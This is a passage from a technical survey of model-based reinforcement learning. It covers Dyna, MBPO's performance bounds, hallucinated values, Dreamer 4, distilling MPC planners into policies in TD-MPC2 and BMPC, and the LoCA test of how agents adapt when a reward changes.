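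*FF-JEPA* (2026) is at the opposite extreme, with a policy prior that proposes plausible robot movements without information about the task. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the prior alone succeeded 3.75% of the time, while a search without the prior succeeded 67.75% of the time. Starting the search from the prior raised the search's success rate by 21 percentage points. Success depended mostly on the search because the network had stored nothing about the goal.

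Search during play can improve even well-trained policies. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) added a short search to trained agents on 24 continuous control tasks. The policy proposes five action sequences, the method improves each with one gradient step through the learned model, and the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence. This significantly improved the underlying policies and took 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. The best results came from a policy that had already learned to imitate a planner, so search still helped after that training.

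More search does not always improve results. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) tested a learned planner that produces a plan without comparing many alternatives. It reports that replacing this planner with an explicit search over the same hidden states lowered the average success rate to 69.3%.

A network that plays without explicit search may still plan ahead internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found representations of future plans in an agent trained without a model. These representations emerged during training together with the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting.

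The number of tasks may matter most. *World Action Planner* (2026) gives a theoretical comparison of planning and imitation for tasks that share the same dynamics. Every observed transition improves the model for all the tasks, whereas an expert's action is a label for only one of them. With K episodes of experience, the planner's shortfall from the best possible return shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. An imitator must divide its K demonstrations among the tasks. But the proof shows an advantage for planning only when the number of tasks is very large compared with the number of states and actions, and it assumes that the planner can evaluate rewards on tasks it has never seen.

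## Dyna, MBPO and Dreamer: training on imagined experience

MuZero's search compares many imagined futures and turns the comparison into a training label. A simpler approach is to imagine one step, or a short sequence of steps, and train on it without any comparison, using the same rule as for real experience. Richard Sutton introduced this approach with Dyna in 1990. In 2025 a much larger system, Dreamer 4, used it to learn to mine diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training.

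### The Dyna loop

The best-known version, Dyna-Q, uses Q-learning, which estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state and action: the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, set out the loop, which has four steps:

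1. Act. The agent takes an action a in the real state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Learn. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
3. Update the model. It trains the model on the same real step.
4. Plan. It picks a state it has visited before and an action it has taken there, asks the model for the reward and next state, and applies the rule from step 2 to the prediction. It does this N times before it acts again.

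Each planning update covers only one step, but many updates together can carry the value of a reward back to much earlier states. Suppose a corridor of ten steps ends in a reward of 1. On the first walk, plain Q-learning changes only the value of the last step, because every earlier step led to a state whose value was still zero. It needs nine more walks to bring the value back to the start. Dyna can do the same without walking the corridor again, given enough imagined updates.

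The program uses each imagined step to make a small, lasting change to Q, and can then discard the step. If Q is a neural network, the change also affects its values for states that the program never imagined. When the agent acts, it picks the action with the highest Q without searching.

Sutton's early experiments used small, deterministic environments, so the model could be a table of what had followed each action, and it was exact for every case it contained.

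### Learned models and replayed experience

Such a table is little more than a memory of real events. Many agents without a model keep a similar memory, called a replay buffer, and train on it repeatedly. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, asked what a learned model adds to this. If the agent only uses the model to predict the results of steps it has already taken, a perfect model produces the same updates as replay, and an imperfect one probably produces worse updates.

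Updates from a model can also be unstable. An example adapted from their paper has two states and one weight w. The value estimate is w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the program always updates state 1 and the model always predicts a move to state 2. With a discount of 0.99, the target for state 1 is 1.98w, nearly twice the current estimate, so w rises. That also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes more than 100 times larger after 50 updates.

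Updating state 2 often enough would bring w back down. The trouble comes from a mismatch between the states the program updates and the states the model predicts. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that it can occur even when the model is accurate. They prove that uniformly replaying whole episodes is stable for simple linear value estimates, because the stored states and the stored transitions match.

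Van Hasselt and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 26 Atari games. SimPLe trains its policy entirely inside a learned model of the game's screen images. Rainbow DQN, which they adjusted slightly for small amounts of data, has no learned model and uses replay. Rainbow DQN matched SimPLe's final median score after 70,000 interactions with each game, compared with SimPLe's 102,400, and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games. It also trained on fewer samples, 3.2 million replayed steps against 15.2 million imagined ones. The two programs differ in other ways too, so the result shows that a good replay agent can beat a model-based one but doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

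Van Hasselt and colleagues expected a learned model to be more useful for choosing actions than for producing training data. A replay buffer has no data on a state the agent has never seen, but a model can generalize to it. The model's mistakes also do less lasting damage when it is used to choose actions. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, an agent that plans with it goes there and gets the experience that can correct the model, whereas an agent that trains on the prediction has already changed its value estimates to include the shortcut. In a small grid world, agents with a tabular model needed fewer steps to complete their training episodes when they searched deeper before acting.

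### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) uses a learned model to predict the outcomes of the *current* policy's actions in old states, which replay cannot supply. Janner, Fu and colleagues designed it for simulated robots and described it in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). The program stores real experience and trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It then picks stored states at random and lets the current policy act for k imagined steps from each (Dyna corresponds to k = 1). A sequence of imagined steps is a *rollout*, and one that starts from a stored real state is a *branched rollout*. The program trains its policy on the imagined steps using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method.

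Several earlier methods started their rollouts at the beginning of the task, so they needed long rollouts to learn about its later stages. Branching lets MBPO practise the 800th step of a task with a rollout of only a few steps.

On a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC already uses replay, and when Janner and colleagues gave it a similarly high number of training updates per real step, it learned only marginally faster. So in this setting, the model added something that replay could not. Janner and colleagues attribute this to model-generated data reducing overfitting, which makes the extra updates safe.

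*When to Trust Your Model* also compared rollout lengths on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best schedule increased the length from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet training on them gave worse results than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

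### The performance bound

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in the model. For rollouts that cover the whole task, it is

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² − 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)

- η[π] is the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and η̂[π] is its expected return in the model.
- r_max is the largest possible reward.
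- ε_m is the model error. It measures the distance between the real and the predicted probabilities of the next state and reward, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The distance is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
- ε_π is the policy shift, the largest such distance in any state between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data.
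- 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

If training raises the return in the model by more than the subtracted terms, the real return must rise too. The horizon appears squared because an error of ε per step can move the imagined states up to tε away from the real ones after t steps, and the return adds up the rewards from all these steps.

This makes the bound very loose. With a model error of 0.01, no policy shift, a largest reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, it subtracts 198, although no policy can earn more than 100.

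For branched rollouts of k steps, the bound becomes

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2 r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ)]

Here η_branch is the return when the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branch point and the new policy then acts in the model for k steps. The first two terms in the brackets come from using states the old policy reached, and they shrink as k grows. The third term grows with every imagined step. It uses ε_m′, the model's error on states the *new* policy visits.

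The first two terms add up to γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ)². Adding another imagined step therefore tightens the bound only if γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′. With a policy shift ε_π of 0.1 and a discount γ of 0.99, the best rollout length is 11 steps if the model error ε_m′ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If the model error exceeds the policy shift, the best length is zero.

Normally, the model's error is known only for the old policy. If this error is ε_m and the policy shift is ε_π, a worst-case analysis must assume an error of ε_m + 2ε_π for the new policy. This is always greater than the policy shift, so under the resulting bound it is best never to use the model. Janner and colleagues measured the error as the policy changed and found that it grew more slowly than the worst case, especially for models trained on more data. With this slower growth, their bound justifies using the model for short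 rollouts, but they found the best lengths by experiment.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposes a more flexible rule that limits the length of rollouts according to the model's uncertainty, so that they stay where the model is reliable. The paper proves a similar guarantee.

### How small errors build up

Short rollouts limit the drift that occurs when a model takes its own predictions as input. Errors can also build up through the value function, however short the rollouts are.

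Suppose a model predicts every state correctly but every reward 0.01 too high, and the discount is 0.99. If a value function trains only on this model, the error in each updated value is 0.01 plus 99% of the error in the next state's value. The bias b converges to the solution of b = 0.01 + 0.99b, which is 1.0, a hundred times the reward error. If the values start out correct and each round updates every state once, the bias is about 0.1 after 10 rounds and 0.5 after 69.

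A search five steps deep that ends in a correct value includes only five wrong rewards. Its bias is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), or about 0.05. The table gives other cases.

| Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|
| Value function trained only on the model | 1.00 |
| Value function with real rewards in half of its updates | 0.50 |
| Five-step search ending in a correct value | 0.05 |
| Five-step search ending in the first value function | 1.00 |
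| Five-step search ending in a value that is 2 too high | 1.95 |

If the bias is the same everywhere, it changes no decisions, because it raises the value of every option equally. But if the model overrates rewards in only one region, an agent with the biased value function will give up as much as 1.0 of real return to stay there, while the five-step search with correct end values will give up at most 0.05.

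The comparison depends on those end values. A search that ends in the biased value function keeps nearly all of that function's bias, as the table shows. With a worse end value, the search does worse than the value function trained on the model.

Search can also make decisions worse when the values at the end of its lookahead are correct. An agent whose values come from real rewards would make no mistake by following them directly, but searching through the faulty model adds an error of up to 0.05 to each decision. The planner doesn't store its search results, so it repeats the mistake at every similar choice until further training corrects the model. If the agent loses 0.05 at every step, its total discounted loss is about 5, compared with 1.0 for an agent that settles once in a region worth 1.0 less than the alternative.

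Once the model is correct, a search that ends in correct values is right at the next decision. The trained value function loses only 1% of its bias with each round of updates, so it needs 69 rounds to lose half.

### Values of states that cannot occur

Real rewards can correct a wrong value only if the agent visits the state. Aminmansour and colleagues studied what happens when the model predicts states that do not exist. Their test environment, Borderworld, is a grid with a goal in the middle and a border that the agent can never enter. In most squares, moving west lowers the agent's horizontal position by one. A neural network that learns this regularity will probably apply it next to the border too and predict that the agent enters the border.

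The value of a border square is arbitrary, because no real experience updates it. If it starts at 1 and the discount is 0.99, Dyna moves the value of walking into the wall towards 0.99. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 50 steps away, walking towards it is worth only about 0.6, so the agent prefers the wall. Aminmansour and colleagues call such arbitrary values *hallucinated values*. They propose that planning harms an agent when it updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones.

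One remedy is to run the model backwards. A *predecessor* model starts from a real state and predicts which state and action could have led to it. If the prediction is wrong, the program assigns a value to a state that doesn't exist, which should do less harm than giving a wrong value to a real one. Van Hasselt and colleagues had made the same argument, and in their grid world backward planning led to faster learning than forward planning. But if a backward rollout continues for several steps, a one-step rule can again update a real state from an imagined one. Aminmansour and colleagues therefore propose updating every imagined state in the rollout directly from the real state where the rollout began.

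In a test in Borderworld, four versions of Dyna started with a value of 1 everywhere and a model that wrongly led into the border. The three that could update the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones learned a little and then stalled, with inflated values next to the border. The fourth, the proposed method, learned to reach the goal.

Aminmansour and colleagues built the flaw into Borderworld by hand, so their tests with learned models on three standard tasks are more informative about ordinary conditions. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three versions did worse than Q-learning without planning. In the third task, balancing a pole, two of the three did better than Q-learning, though the proposed method did better still. Continuing to train the model during learning did not change the overall pattern. This extra training can correct hallucinated values that are too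 high but, as with MuZero's underestimates, not values so low that the agent avoids the states they belong to.

Zhao instead trains a separate network to predict whether the agent can reach an imagined state. Rejecting unreachable states significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

### Dreamer 4: a policy trained inside a world model

Dreamer relies on imagination more heavily than Dyna, because its policy learns by acting inside the model. Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 1,400 hours of its own play. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses only a fixed set of recordings, 2,541 hours of play by human contractors. Its training has three phases:

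1. A large network, the world model, learns to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The same network learns to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks.
3. The policy practises in imagination. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates what follows, and the program trains the policy and a value function on the result.

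In the third phase, the world model stays frozen and only the small parts of the network that output actions and values change. The value function trains towards the target

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}]

where r is the predicted reward, v the estimated value and c is 0 at the end of an episode and 1 otherwise. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the later imagined steps instead of the value estimate. At the end of the rollout, the target is simply the value estimate. MuZero's value targets for Atari games contain several real rewards, but everything in this target is a prediction. Dreamer 4 uses a discount of 0.997, so a constant reward error of 0.01 would settle at a bias of 3.3.

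Hafner and colleagues take several precautions against errors. In phase two, the program trains the policy to imitate only sequences in which the player completed a task, but it trains the world model's predictions on an unselected sample of the recordings, because training only on successes would make them too optimistic. When the world model generates video, the program adds slight noise to the earlier frames to make the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the imitation policy from phase two. Finally, the policy update depends only on whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not on the size of the difference. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance tasks with different rewards, but it also means that a hugely overestimated return changes the policy no more than a slightly overestimated one.

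The agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each in a new world, with a fixed series of prompts specifying each task in turn. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. Training on imagined experience improved on the imitation policy most at the hardest stages and made the agent faster as well as more reliable.

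The world model is still far from a full copy of Minecraft. Human players completed 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside it, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. Because the agent does not play the real game during training, it cannot discover and correct such mistakes.

### Alver and Precup's comparison

Alver and Precup asked when planning at decision time works better than training a value function on imagined experience, as Dyna does, and when it works worse. They first compared simple versions of both in a small grid world. The decision-time planner simulates a fixed policy from the current state and improves on it by one step. The background planner, a form of Dyna, updates its values until they stop changing, which gives it the best policy according to the model.

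The background policy therefore always does at least as well as the decision-time policy *in the model*. Alver and Precup prove that it also does at least as well in reality if the model ranks the two policies correctly, and no better if the model ranks them in the wrong order. They confirmed this with a series of ten models in which the goal moved in stages from a misleading place to the right one. Decision-time planning did better with the first five models and background planning with the last five. When the agents started with a misleading model and learned a better one from experience, background planning was worse at first and better later. These results partly reflect how thoroughly each agent plans, because an agent that optimizes more fully against a model gains more from a good model and loses more from a bad one.

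In the second comparison, both agents used neural networks in small mazes, some with lava to avoid. The decision-time agent trained its values only on real experience and searched 1, 5 or 15 steps through its model before acting. The background agent trained on real steps only, on equal numbers of real and imagined steps, or on imagined steps only. Deeper search made the decision-time agent slightly worse. Imagined experience did more harm to the background agent. It slowed the agent down and, when used alone, could keep it from getting near the best possible performance, especially in mazes that were harder to model. This happened even though each imagined step started from a real observation and went only one step ahead, so the model never had to build on its own predictions.

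Alver and Precup then moved the trained agents to new lava mazes. When the agents kept learning, the background agent adapted more slowly than the decision-time agent. They had predicted this, because the background agent's model would keep generating experience that resembled the old mazes. When the agents had to perform immediately, the decision-time agent did significantly better at every level of difficulty, because it could still search while the background agent could only use its stored values.

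The mazes were small, and the background agent began training on imagined steps immediately, before its model had learned much. Alver and Precup chose the immediate start to keep the comparison fair, but acknowledge that training the model first, as SimPLe and DreamerV2 do, can reduce or even prevent the harm. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about a system like Dreamer 4, which finishes training its world model before its policy takes any imagined steps.

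## Simulated walking robots: copying a planner into a controller

Dreamer trains its policy inside a model, without a planner. Many robot-control systems instead use a planner to choose movements and train a policy network alongside it. Planning at every step is often too slow for a real robot, so it would be useful if the network could replace the planner after training. Whether this works depends on what the network learned from the planner.

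### Model predictive control

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. Each new plan starts from a real observation, which limits the effect of errors in the model.

A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, so a planner can't try every option. Instead it samples actions from a *proposal*, a probability distribution that plays the same role as the policy prior in tree search. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, mostly used a planner that works as follows:

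1. Make 250 imagined copies of the robot in its current state.
2. Draw an action for each copy from the proposal, and use the model to predict the next state and reward.
3. Resample the copies in favour of those that are doing well, so that good lines of action multiply and bad ones die out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans are ten steps long. Then pick a surviving copy at random and carry out its first action.

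One decision takes 2,500 predictions. The program stores the action, the reward and the resulting state for training, and discards the imagined copies.

### A perfect model without a good proposal

Byravan and colleagues simulated an eight-joint ant and a 20-joint humanoid robot, the OP3. Each had to walk forward, walk backward and complete a "target pose" task, in which it moved to a given place, took up a given posture and then received a new target. The humanoid's targets came from thousands of recorded human poses.

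The first experiments tested planning alone, with 2,000 samples and 30-step plans. The model was either the exact simulator or a network trained on a successful agent's data. The proposal was either random or a network pre-trained to imitate the successful agent without seeing the goal.

| Model | Proposal | Ant, forward | Ant, target pose | OP3, forward | OP3, backward | OP3, target pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
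| No planning | random | 0 | 197 | 5 | −14 | 9 |
| Exact | random | 717 | 378 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| No planning | pre-trained | 615 | 56 | 277 | 318 | 36 |
| Exact | pre-trained | 1,064 | 373 | 112 | 472 | 178 |
| Learned | pre-trained | 1,177 | 420 | 247 | 473 | 170 |
| Successful agent | | 1,580 | 650 | 480 | 570 | 730 |

With a random proposal, planning barely worked for the humanoid, even with a perfect model. A simplified calculation suggests why. If an action is useful only when every joint moves in the right direction, a random guess gets all eight of the ant's joints right once in 256 tries, but all 20 of the humanoid's only once in about a million. Planning is also harder for the humanoid because its episodes end when it falls.

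The pre-trained proposal helped the humanoid a lot, although planning from it lowered the score for walking forward. The learned model did about as well as, or better than, the exact one, so the model's accuracy was not the main limit on performance.

Spieler and Behnke saw a similar effect in their planner, Dream-MPC. When they replaced the policy's suggested action sequences with 512 random ones and allowed more steps to improve them, the score for a running humanoid fell from 531 to 7. On Acrobot, which has a single motor, the score fell only from 596 to 554.

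### A policy that depends on its planner

Byravan and colleagues then trained everything from scratch, using the policy as the planner's proposal. During training, each action was equally likely to come from the planner or directly from the policy, which worked slightly better than always planning. They trained the policy with MPO, a model-free method that can learn from data collected by a different decision-maker (*off-policy* learning).

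On the target-pose tasks, this agent clearly outperformed ordinary MPO while the planner was running. Without the planner, its policy tended to do only about as well as one trained by MPO alone. The planner had found better behaviour early in training, but the policy had not learned it. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the planner's behaviour was too different from the policy's for off-policy learning to work well.

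On the easier task of walking backward, however, the policy performed about as well without the planner. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that using search only to collect data improved MuZero's network on most tasks.

The remedy was to train the policy to imitate the recorded actions as well. The combined objective, which training maximizes, is

J(θ) = α · E[exp(Q(s, a′)/η) · log π_θ(a′|s)] + β · E[log π_θ(a|s)]

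Here a′ is an action sampled from a recent copy of the policy, and a is the action the robot took in state s. Q is the learned value of an action, η controls how strongly training favours high values, and α and β weight the two terms.

Both terms make certain actions more likely. The first selects from actions that the policy suggests. The planner's experience affects this term only indirectly, by providing the states and training Q. The second directly raises the probability of the planner's actions.

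In an invented example, the policy's actions for one joint follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the planner finds that 0.8 works best. The policy samples an action that large about once in 30,000 tries. The first term can move the policy there gradually if Q rises steadily between 0 and 0.8. If Q dips in between, the policy may stay near 0 even when Q is correctly highest at 0.8. The imitation term pulls the mean towards 0.8 at once.

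Imitating the planner can lock in poor behaviour if the planner can't improve on the policy, as with the random policies at the start of these experiments. The value-based term gives the policy another way to improve.

With both terms, the agent learned faster on the target-pose tasks and did better than the other versions, with or without the planner. Byravan and colleagues conclude that a policy can absorb a planner without any loss of performance. But imitation also helped an agent that had no planner and could only copy its own past actions, so not all of the benefit came from copying the planner. The researchers suspect that imitation also keeps MPO from narrowing its range of actions too early.

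### The same gap in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 also trains its policy on the planner's experience without imitating the planner's choices. For each decision, it generates 512 action sequences, 24 of them from its policy, and repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best 64. The plans cover only three steps, so the value function has to estimate the return from all later steps.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* found that TD-MPC2's policy nearly matched its planner on a simple walking robot but fell far behind it on a humanoid and a dog. The paper's method, BMPC, keeps TD-MPC2's world model and planner but trains the policy to imitate the planner, as in expert iteration.

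Spieler and Behnke tested both methods with and without planning. The first five tasks in the table have a maximum score of 1,000. The last three come from HumanoidBench, where the robot has two dexterous hands and 61 action dimensions.

| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, policy only | BMPC, planner | BMPC, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 595 | 551 | 587 | 564 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
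| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Humanoid Walk | 899 | 142 | 917 | 930 |
| Humanoid Run | 344 | 65 | 528 | 458 |
| Slide | 237 | 14 | 442 | 250 |
| Stair | 100 | 24 | 403 | 208 |
| Maze | 169 | 111 | 349 | 121 |

After imitation training, the policy scored nearly as well without its planner as with it for the dog and the simpler humanoid. On the three HumanoidBench tasks, it still scored 43% to 65% lower without the planner. These are averages over only three training runs, but the differences are large.

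BMPC's policy learns the mean and spread of the planner's action distribution instead of just the action taken. BMPC reruns the planner to refresh some of its stored labels, as MuZero's Reanalyse does, and saves the new labels for reuse. The number of samples it replans is only about 0.8% of the number it trains on, compared with 99% or more in similar methods. Replanning adds 10–20% to the training time. On seven difficult tasks, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a good score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

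### Why imitation also improves the planner

BMPC scores higher than TD-MPC2 on many of these tasks even when both use their planners. An experiment on Dog Run and Humanoid Run suggests that this advantage comes from how the value function is trained, rather than from a policy that proposes better actions to the planner. TD-MPC2 did not improve when an imitating policy only guided its planner, but it did when the value function also learned to evaluate that policy.

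The value function estimates how well the robot will do if the *policy* takes over at the end of the plan. If the policy can barely walk, the planner compares three-step plans by how well a poor walker would continue from each. After the policy has learned to imitate the planner, the value function assumes a policy that behaves much more like the planner, which will actually be in control.

Lin and colleagues trace TD-MPC2's inflated values to the same mismatch. The planner avoids overrated actions, so their values go uncorrected. This makes the policy worse and widens the mismatch. Planning partly hides the problem. With a perfect model and search and a discount of 0.99, their bounds imply that a value error of at most ξ can lower a greedy policy's return by up to 198ξ, but a three-step planner's by only about 65ξ.

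Their method, TD-M(PC)², trains the policy by minimizing

L = −E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)]

where a is an action sampled from the policy π, and μ is the planner's stored action distribution. The first term favours high values, the second keeps the policy varied, and the third penalizes actions the planner was unlikely to take. Setting β to zero gives TD-MPC2's objective.

This change takes fewer than ten lines of code and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average final score on HumanoidBench's walking and balancing tasks, excluding one task scored on a different scale. On seven simpler tasks the average gain was slight and came mainly from the simulated dog. A version that only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it, so pure imitation can work despite the risk of getting stuck. BMPC reduces that risk by rewarding varied actions and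 adding noise when it replans.

On Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and too low by the end. The problem may therefore be more complex than steady overestimation. BMPC's errors were smaller than TD-MPC2's.

Another test used TD-MPC2's value networks to rate the behaviour of BMPC's much stronger policy. A network trained without a planner gave every episode nearly the same value, which was far too low. One trained with the planner also gave values that were too low, but by much less. The planner's experience had therefore taught the value function something about good movements, even though TD-MPC2's own policy could not perform them. Learning from the consequences of planned actions can improve the value function while the policy stays poor, whereas imitating the planner's choices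 changes the policy directly.

### How much of the plan to copy

Later methods combine the two kinds of learning in different proportions. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) treats the planner's action distribution as a prior for the policy and shows that several earlier methods are special cases of this approach. BOOM, described in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, trains the policy to maximize value and imitate the planner, weighting the planner's actions by their value.

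Most of these methods copy only the first action of each plan. Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning*, prove that if the model is exact and the plans are optimal, a policy that copies the first action of the plan from every state is at least as good as the old one in every state. It doesn't need the later actions because it has a new plan to copy in each state it reaches. Longer plans do not always produce a better policy.

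The later steps of a plan matter more if the policy will keep guiding a planner, because the planner needs suggestions for whole sequences of actions. *Fast World Planner* (2026) points out that a policy trained to match only the first action doesn't learn the rest of the plan, and trains a policy that proposes several actions at once.

A planner can also teach a policy through the reward. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) uses plans during training to shape the reward for a walking humanoid. The policy learned to follow a target speed sooner than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, even though planning made each training round slightly longer.

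### What transferred to new tasks

A model of a robot's body should be useful for any task with the same body. Byravan and colleagues tested this by giving agents a model from an earlier task, either frozen or trained further. In other runs they transferred a proposal network whose inputs described the robot's body but not its goal. This proposal guided the agent at first, and the new policy gradually replaced it.

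| Earlier task → new task | Effect of the old model | Effect of the old proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Target pose → same task | little | faster learning |
| Walking forward → target pose | little | slower learning, lower final score |
| Target pose → walking backward | little | slower learning, lower final score |
| Target pose → walking forward, ant | no improvement | much faster learning |
| Target pose → walking forward, OP3 | faster at first, lower final score | faster at first, lower final score |

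Neither transferred reliably. Most surprisingly, even a ready-made model of the same body on the same task barely sped up learning (first row), so learning the model was evidently not what held the agent back. This fits the earlier tests, in which planning with a perfect model failed without a good proposal.

The old proposal helped only when the movements it generated suited the new task. A proposal trained on walking forward generated too narrow a range of movements for reaching varied poses, and one trained on target poses was unlikely to generate backward walking. Transferring the model as well brought no further gain on the target-pose task. Byravan and colleagues suggest that a proposal trained on more diverse tasks might work better with planning.

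## When a reward changes: tests of how fast learned conclusions are revised

Byravan and colleagues moved their robots to entirely different tasks. A more precise test of what an agent has stored is to change one reward, keep everything else the same, and see how much of the agent's behaviour changes. Computer scientists adapted this method from psychology in 2020, and several well-known planning agents did badly on it.

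### Habits and devalued food

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour to experiments on rodents. The two look alike until the outcome of an action loses its value. A goal-directed animal acts because it expects and wants a particular outcome, while a habitual animal responds to the situation whatever the outcome is now worth.

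*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a typical test. Mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of liquid food. Before each test, they had 45 minutes to fill up on either that flavour or another one. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the mice had to rely on what they already knew. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other, which is goal-directed behaviour. A purely habitual mouse would press equally often after either flavour, and the distilled policy at the maze fork is habitual in this sense.

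Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if a devaluation procedure leaves the outcome fairly attractive, people who keep working for it may look habitual when they are still pursuing a goal. Similarly, a computer agent can fail this kind of test simply because it never properly learned that the reward changed.

### The LoCA test

In the mouse test, the lever is one step from the food. A harder question is whether news about an outcome reaches choices made many steps earlier. To test this in computer programs, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. It has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends of an environment, and three phases:

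1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains throughout the environment until its behaviour settles.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, in a zone it can't leave, so it sees the new reward repeatedly and nothing else.
3. The agent can explore the whole environment again. At intervals, the researchers pause its training and check whether it heads for T2 from starting points about midway between the goals.

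The first environment was a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, with a discount of 0.97. Since 0.97²³ is about one half, T1 is the better goal in phase 1 unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T1. Changing one reward therefore reverses the best action in nearly every square, although the agent sees the change in only one place.

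By the end of phase 2, an agent could have all the information it needs, because it has seen the new reward at T1 and nothing at T2 has changed. An ideal planner would head for T2 as soon as phase 3 begins. The *LoCA regret* measures how far an agent falls short of this:

regret = Σ (1 − f_i) · Δ

Here f_i is the fraction of test episodes that reach T2 in time at the i-th check, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that always fails for 5,000 steps and always succeeds afterwards has a regret of 5,000.

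| Task | Method | Regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | planner that recomputes the value of every state | 0.00 |
| Grid | planner that updates only the current state | 1.72 |
| Grid | planner with a two-step model | 24.87 |
| Grid | planner with a five-step model | 34.77 |
| Grid | Sarsa | 14.92 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best setting | 2.24 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa | 7.30 |

Sarsa is a model-free method that learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must either climb a hill (T1) or nearly stop in the valley (T2). Results from the two tasks are not comparable.

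The planner that recomputes every value had no regret even when its model learned at a tenth of the usual speed, so the test separates the ability to revise from the speed of learning. MuZero did much better than Sarsa, but only because of what it had learned in the first two phases. When both started from scratch on the changed task, the same MuZero setting had a regret of 15.21 and Sarsa 12.55. Other MuZero settings had LoCA regrets of up to 6.12. This was a weak result for a program that had set records on Atari games, because the task's state consists of only a position and a velocity.

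### Four failure modes

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They measured the agent's average return from starting points all over the environment and compared it with the best possible return. An agent counts as adaptive if it comes close to the best return in phase 2, while its training is still confined to the zone around T1. Their experiments identified four reasons for failure:

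1. The planner updates only the value of the current state. In phase 2 the agent is always near T1, so values everywhere else still reflect the old reward of 4.
2. The model's predictions assume the old policy. A model that predicts where an action will lead after two steps must assume something about the second action. Away from T1, it continues to assume that the agent will head for T1.
3. A large replay buffer still contains old rewards, which interfere with what the model learns from new ones.
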